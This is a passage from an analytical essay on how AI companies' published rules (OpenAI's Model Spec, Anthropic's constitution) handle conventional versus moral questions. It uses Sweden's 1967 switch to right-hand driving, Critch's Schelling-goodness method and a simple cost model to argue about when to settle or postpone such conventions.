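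Consent also matters for one of the October changes, in which OpenAI moved control of side effects from root level to user level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets this and reports the assessment of Claude Opus, Anthropic's model, that the move made no practical difference given what users could already do. The hard rules against serious harm remain, but side effects often fall on third parties. A user can accept the risk that an agent will delete her own files, but she can't accept it for a stranger whose files are on the same server. Judged by the five questions, a user may adjust part of the rule but not all of it, and a single level of authority doesn't separate the two parts.

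People also disagree about what belongs on the adjustable side. Mowshowitz objects that the guidance OpenAI retired as "style" included "love humanity" and "be curious", which he wanted the company to promote instead. Settling this disagreement requires asking whether an assistant without love for humanity would be as good if everyone were used to it. That is a moral question, and looking at who may override a rule can't answer it.

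OpenAI says that models often work in areas where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". This could mean that several answers are correct, or that one is correct but people can't agree on which. If several are correct, publishing one can help make it the right one to follow, because people can then rely on it. If people merely disagree, publishing the company's choice makes it easier to criticize but does nothing to make it right. OpenAI's other reasons for having a Spec cover both cases, since it wants people to be able to coordinate around a public target, debate the rules and ask for changes.

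Anthropic's approach gives less weight to rules. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company treats it as the final authority on them. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles of action. It does include some fixed constraints, such as the rule that Claude must never provide meaningful help with bioweapons attacks (Fortune, 2026). The two companies therefore agree with each other, and with the table of twelve, on the clearest case. Anthropic leaves open whether Claude has moral status. This is right because a company's decision can't settle that question, though the company still has to decide how to act in the meantime.

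In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany finds that much of the constitution consists of broad principles rather than clear-cut rules, though it also ranks priorities and distinguishes strong duties from weak ones. He says it generally puts Anthropic's own interests ahead of those of users and of operators, the companies that deploy Claude. Some order among the three is necessary, and more than one would be workable. But a company that puts itself first has chosen the order that suits it, and the people lower down have better reason to accept that order if they had some say in it.

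Anthropic says its constitution is for its general-access models and that some specialized models don't fully fit it. Such exceptions to a conventional rule are harmless if the people who deal with the specialized model know about them. But an exception that let a model deceive the public would be wrong even if every party to the contract had agreed to it.

OpenAI has announced at least five revisions of the Spec since September 2025, and Anthropic expects its constitution to change in important ways. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early to make that document hard to amend, but notes that Anthropic doesn't say who must approve a change. When a company revises one of the open parts, developers and users have to learn the new rule and adjust to one another again, even if it is only as good as the old one. That is a reason to put off revising an open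 part, but not a reason to put off correcting a mistake in a fixed part.

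## What research can and cannot settle

A company that is unsure of its rules could leave the hard questions open until researchers have answered them, perhaps with the help of AI systems far better than today's. That is a reasonable way to treat the question of whether an AI system can be wronged. For conventional questions, there is an argument that it can't work:

1. The correct answer to a conventional question is the one that people share.
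2. On some of these questions, people don't yet share an answer.
3. Research finds out what is already so.
4. So no researcher, however able or well equipped with AI, can now discover the answers to those questions.

Suppose an island will open its first road next year, and the islanders ask brilliant researchers which side they should drive on. Unless something about the island favours one side, there is no correct side to find. All there is to know for now is that either side will do if everyone keeps to it, and the researchers already know that.

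### Testing the premises

The first premise is true by definition, so the danger is applying it to a question that isn't conventional. Even which side of the road to drive on can be such a question. Before 1967 Swedes drove on the left, but almost all their cars had the steering wheel on the left, which put the driver beside the kerb with a poor view when overtaking. Roesel (2017), in *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety*, estimates that the change to the right cut the risk of accidents, injuries and deaths by about 30 per cent, and that an earlier change would have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966.

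Roesel got these figures by matching Sweden with other European countries on accident data from after 1967, when all of them drove on the right in left-hand-drive cars, and then measuring how much worse Sweden had done before the switch. This assumes that nothing else had made Swedish roads unusually dangerous, which is hard to check. If the estimate is roughly right, researchers in the 1950s could have discovered which side Sweden should adopt, but drivers would still have had to keep left until the country switched.

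The second premise can fail when people already share an answer without realizing it. For example, publishers may be arguing about five signs for AI-made pictures when readers everywhere already understand one of them. A survey would show this. It could also show that people don't share an answer they think they share, as when freelancers wrongly believed that their clients could usually spot AI use.

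As for the third premise, researchers can do more than find things out. They can also design a proposal that people are likely to adopt and work out how to help them adopt it. *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, by the American highway official David Baldwin, describes how much of this work the Swedes did. In simulators, drivers who switched from left to right and back made more mistakes than drivers who had stayed on the left, so the planners decided not to train anyone on the right in advance. Photographs showed that 70 per cent of pedestrians looked right before stepping off the kerb and only 15 per cent looked left. In the first days after the change, nearly 150,000 volunteers stood at busy crossings to remind people.

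A well-researched proposal does not by itself change which answer is correct. Tredje lagutskottet's *Utlåtande i anledning av väckt motion om uppskov med övergången till högertrafik* (1967), a Swedish parliamentary committee's report, recounts how official inquiries recommended driving on the right in 1935, 1940, 1945 and 1954. The left remained the correct side for Swedish drivers throughout those years.

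The argument therefore holds, but only in a narrower form. Researchers can exclude bad answers, find that a question was never conventional, and make one acceptable answer easier to adopt. If several acceptable answers remain, researchers can't discover which is correct.

### Reasoning about what everyone would say

Perhaps a good enough reasoner could work out in advance what people will settle on. Andrew Critch's LessWrong essay *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) develops a method that looks suited to this. He begins with two friends who have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow during the day but haven't named a place. If one of them has lost her phone, she can't tell whether the other is guessing too. If the network is down across the city, each knows that both are guessing, and Critch expects them to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon.

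The guess gets safer as more people join in. If each person is more likely than not to think of the Eiffel Tower, the chance that a majority thinks of it rises as the group grows, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. People who are more confident are more willing to make the trip, and their willingness makes the others more confident. Critch calls this the Schelling participation effect.

He then defines the "Schelling version" of a multiple-choice question *Q* for a population *P*. It asks what *P*'s most common answer to *Q* would be if each member answered separately and it were common knowledge that all of them were trying to give the most common answer. His main example is whether stealing is good or bad, and his population is every plausible civilization. The argument runs:

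1. A civilization whose members can rely on keeping their resources can make long-term plans, and it wastes less on guarding against theft.
2. The case for "stealing is good" works only in contrived circumstances.
3. Anyone who thinks about it will notice this difference and expect others to notice it.
4. So beings who were trying to agree would say "bad".

Critch stresses that "Schelling-bad" describes what people would say in an imagined game and does not mean "bad". A civilization could recognize the answer without endorsing it, or endorse it but not obey it.

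Critch's method needs a "base case", a simple fact that favours one answer. Stealing has one, so by the five-question test it isn't a conventional question. Which side of the road to drive on has no base case for beings from different worlds. Critch argues that an exact tie is very unlikely, so one answer would probably win, though we may be unable to tell which. But even if he is right and 50.1 per cent of civilizations would say "left", that would give the islanders no reason to drive on the left, because they need to match one another, not most civilizations.

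A narrower population gives the method more information to use, because its members share a history. If newspaper readers tried to agree on a sign for AI-made pictures, most would probably choose the letters "AI". That forecast is useful, and it is a good argument for proposing the letters. But such forecasts can be wrong, as one of Critch's own examples shows. Suppose 10 per cent of a population says "good" for a simple reason, 20 per cent says "bad" for a simple reason and 70 per cent says "good" for a reason that is hard to follow. Someone who understands only the simple reasons will see twice as much support for "bad" as for "good" and wrongly predict that most people say "bad".

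The method comes closest to settling a question when the people or machines concerned actually play the game. Critch suggests that AI agents that can't share their users' private data might use it to choose a common protocol. If both agents reason this way and act on the result, they can coordinate without exchanging messages. But if one agent's maker has told it to follow some other rule, they will fail to coordinate even if the other agent reasons perfectly.

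### Why a correct forecast is not acceptance

A forecast can tell us which answer will be correct without making it correct yet. On the evening of 2 September 1967, Swedish drivers knew that their country was about to switch to driving on the right. The government had fixed the date years before, and posters, schools and a hit song had publicised it. But anyone who drove on the right that evening, while others still kept to the left, would have met traffic head-on.

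Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. Suppose publishers are choosing between a circle and a triangle, and each wants to use the sign most others will use. If they all trust the same forecaster, they will adopt whichever sign she predicts. Either prediction would come true, so no evidence could determine which she should make, and by making one she in effect chooses for them. An AI system that a billion people consult could be in her position, and any publisher who preferred the other sign could fairly ask how it made the choice.

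### Leaving questions to later researchers

Several writers want to postpone value questions until someone can think about them better. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, but only once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this would be much better than locking in current values.

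A follow-up, Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, describes the researcher Carl Shulman's proposal for finding out which AI systems to trust. Developers would build several superintelligences that form their beliefs in different ways and test them on hard questions whose answers people can check. The most successful would then take on philosophical questions whose answers nobody can check. In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill argued more generally against haste. He said that we don't know enough about the best possible future to aim directly at it, and that making today's best guesses permanent could build in errors nobody can yet see.

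These are good reasons to postpone a question if it has a correct answer that we could get wrong, and Shulman's test assumes that it does. A method that does well in chemistry and history may also do well on whether an AI system can suffer, although a question that nobody can check might require different skills. But if the question is which side of the road the islanders should drive on, the best system could only ask about their cars and then say that either side will do, while a worse system might confidently say "left".

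If the islanders authorize an AI system to choose, rather than only to investigate, and then follow its choice, the system can settle the question as a government could. In the terms of *determinatio*, it would be the authority. Its intelligence would give it no special claim to that role, because the options left by then are equally acceptable and a coin toss would do as well. The important question is whether the islanders have reason to accept the method of choosing, especially if some of them prefer the other side.

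Reflection can do some harm on conventional questions. Bentham's Bulldog wants AI systems whose values shift as they think. A shift may be an improvement if it concerns deception or suffering, but if a system changes the form of a label, everyone has to learn the new one for no gain. MacAskill's worry about hidden errors also applies less to labels, although a choice that seems arbitrary may not be, as with Sweden's left-hand traffic.

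### What waiting cost in Sweden

By the time Swedes changed sides, the change had become very expensive. Baldwin gives the estimates that officials made over the years:

| Year | Estimated cost in kronor |
|---|---|
| **1943** | 16 million |
| **1946** | 27 million |
| **1959** | 215 million |
| **1967** | Over 600 million |

Inflation accounts for some of the rise, but the country also had far more vehicles and roads to convert. By 1967 slightly more than half the money went on buses, trams and other vehicles, about 40 per cent on streets and traffic controls, and 5 per cent on information and training. Workers replaced or put up some 220,000 signs. They painted the new road markings white, and officials told drivers to obey the old yellow lines until the day of the change and the white ones afterwards.

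Sweden's switch to driving on the right took effect at five o'clock on a Sunday morning. In most of the country, traffic stopped for only five hours. Popular Science reports 157 accidents that day, far fewer than usual and few of them serious. According to Baldwin, the average driver slipped back to the left at least once in the following weeks. Most voters had rejected the change in 1955, but about two months after it took effect, 57 per cent of Swedes were in favour and 20 per cent were against.

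The official count of road deaths, in Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2014* (2015), a report by Sweden's transport statistics agency, is harder to interpret:

| | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 | 1969 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Road deaths** | 1,313 | 1,313 | 1,077 | 1,262 | 1,275 | 1,307 |

Deaths fell by 18 per cent in 1967, though people drove on the right for only the last four months of the year. Unusual caution and lower speed limits probably explain part of the fall. By 1970 deaths had almost returned to their earlier level. This doesn't refute Roesel, because traffic was growing and deaths per car kept falling, as Popular Science points out. But nobody could have seen a lasting 30 per cent improvement in the yearly totals.

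In early 1967 a member of parliament named Rubin proposed delaying the change by two more years, partly so that scientists could study which side was safer. Tredje lagutskottet rejected the idea. The commission in charge of the change had estimated that a two-year delay would cost at least 100 million kronor, more than half of it for buses already on order without doors on the left. The committee also saw no notable gain in safety from waiting. If Roesel is right that the change saved 4,000 lives over fourteen years, or about 290 a year, the delay would have lost some 570 lives.

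### When to choose

Sweden's delay was harmful because one side was better for Swedish cars. Choosing early has the opposite risk. Conventions are path dependent, so people can get used to a poor rule and find it hard to leave.

A simple model helps to compare the two. Suppose researchers need *T* years to find out whether one of the possible rules is better than the others. If people wait, they lose *c* a year because rival rules are in use. If they choose now, there is a chance *p* that they choose a worse rule. In that case they lose *d* a year until the research is finished, and then pay *K* to change. Choosing now is better when

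*p*(*Td* + *K*) < *Tc*.

Suppose the research takes two years, *c* is 10, *d* is 5 and *p* is one quarter. If the loss from changing later, *K*, is 30, choosing now is better, with an average loss of 10 compared with 20 for waiting. If *K* is 100, the average loss from choosing now rises to 27.5, and it is better to wait. If changing would cause a greater loss than keeping the worse rule for good, people will never change, and *K* is the loss from keeping it.

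For a wholly conventional question, *p* is zero. Researchers can't find a better rule because none exists, so there is nothing to gain by waiting for their results. The form of a sign for AI-made content is an almost wholly conventional question, and several rival signs are already in use. Each year adds people who will have to unlearn one of them, so waiting also makes eventual agreement harder. The model doesn't include this effect.

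Compute thresholds are at the other extreme. Regulators lose little by using different figures, and the facts about which models are dangerous change within months. So they have good reason to keep some threshold in force but little reason to rush to agree on a shared one.

Disclosure rules fall somewhere between. Researchers are still learning what readers assume about unmarked text, and the stigma of admitting AI use may fade. A group that needs a rule now can adopt one and set a date for reviewing it. It can also keep *K* low. In the years before Sweden switched to driving on the right, Swedish companies bought 1,500 new buses with doors on both sides, which could run in left-hand or right-hand traffic. Similarly, software can read two watermark formats, and its makers can drop one later without anybody having to learn anything.

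A *p* of zero is not always a reason to hurry, though. When the people concerned want different answers, an early choice usually favors whoever is ready first, and with AI that is often the company whose product is already on sale. Waiting six months so that the others can take part in choosing may be worthwhile, even if researchers learn nothing in the meantime.
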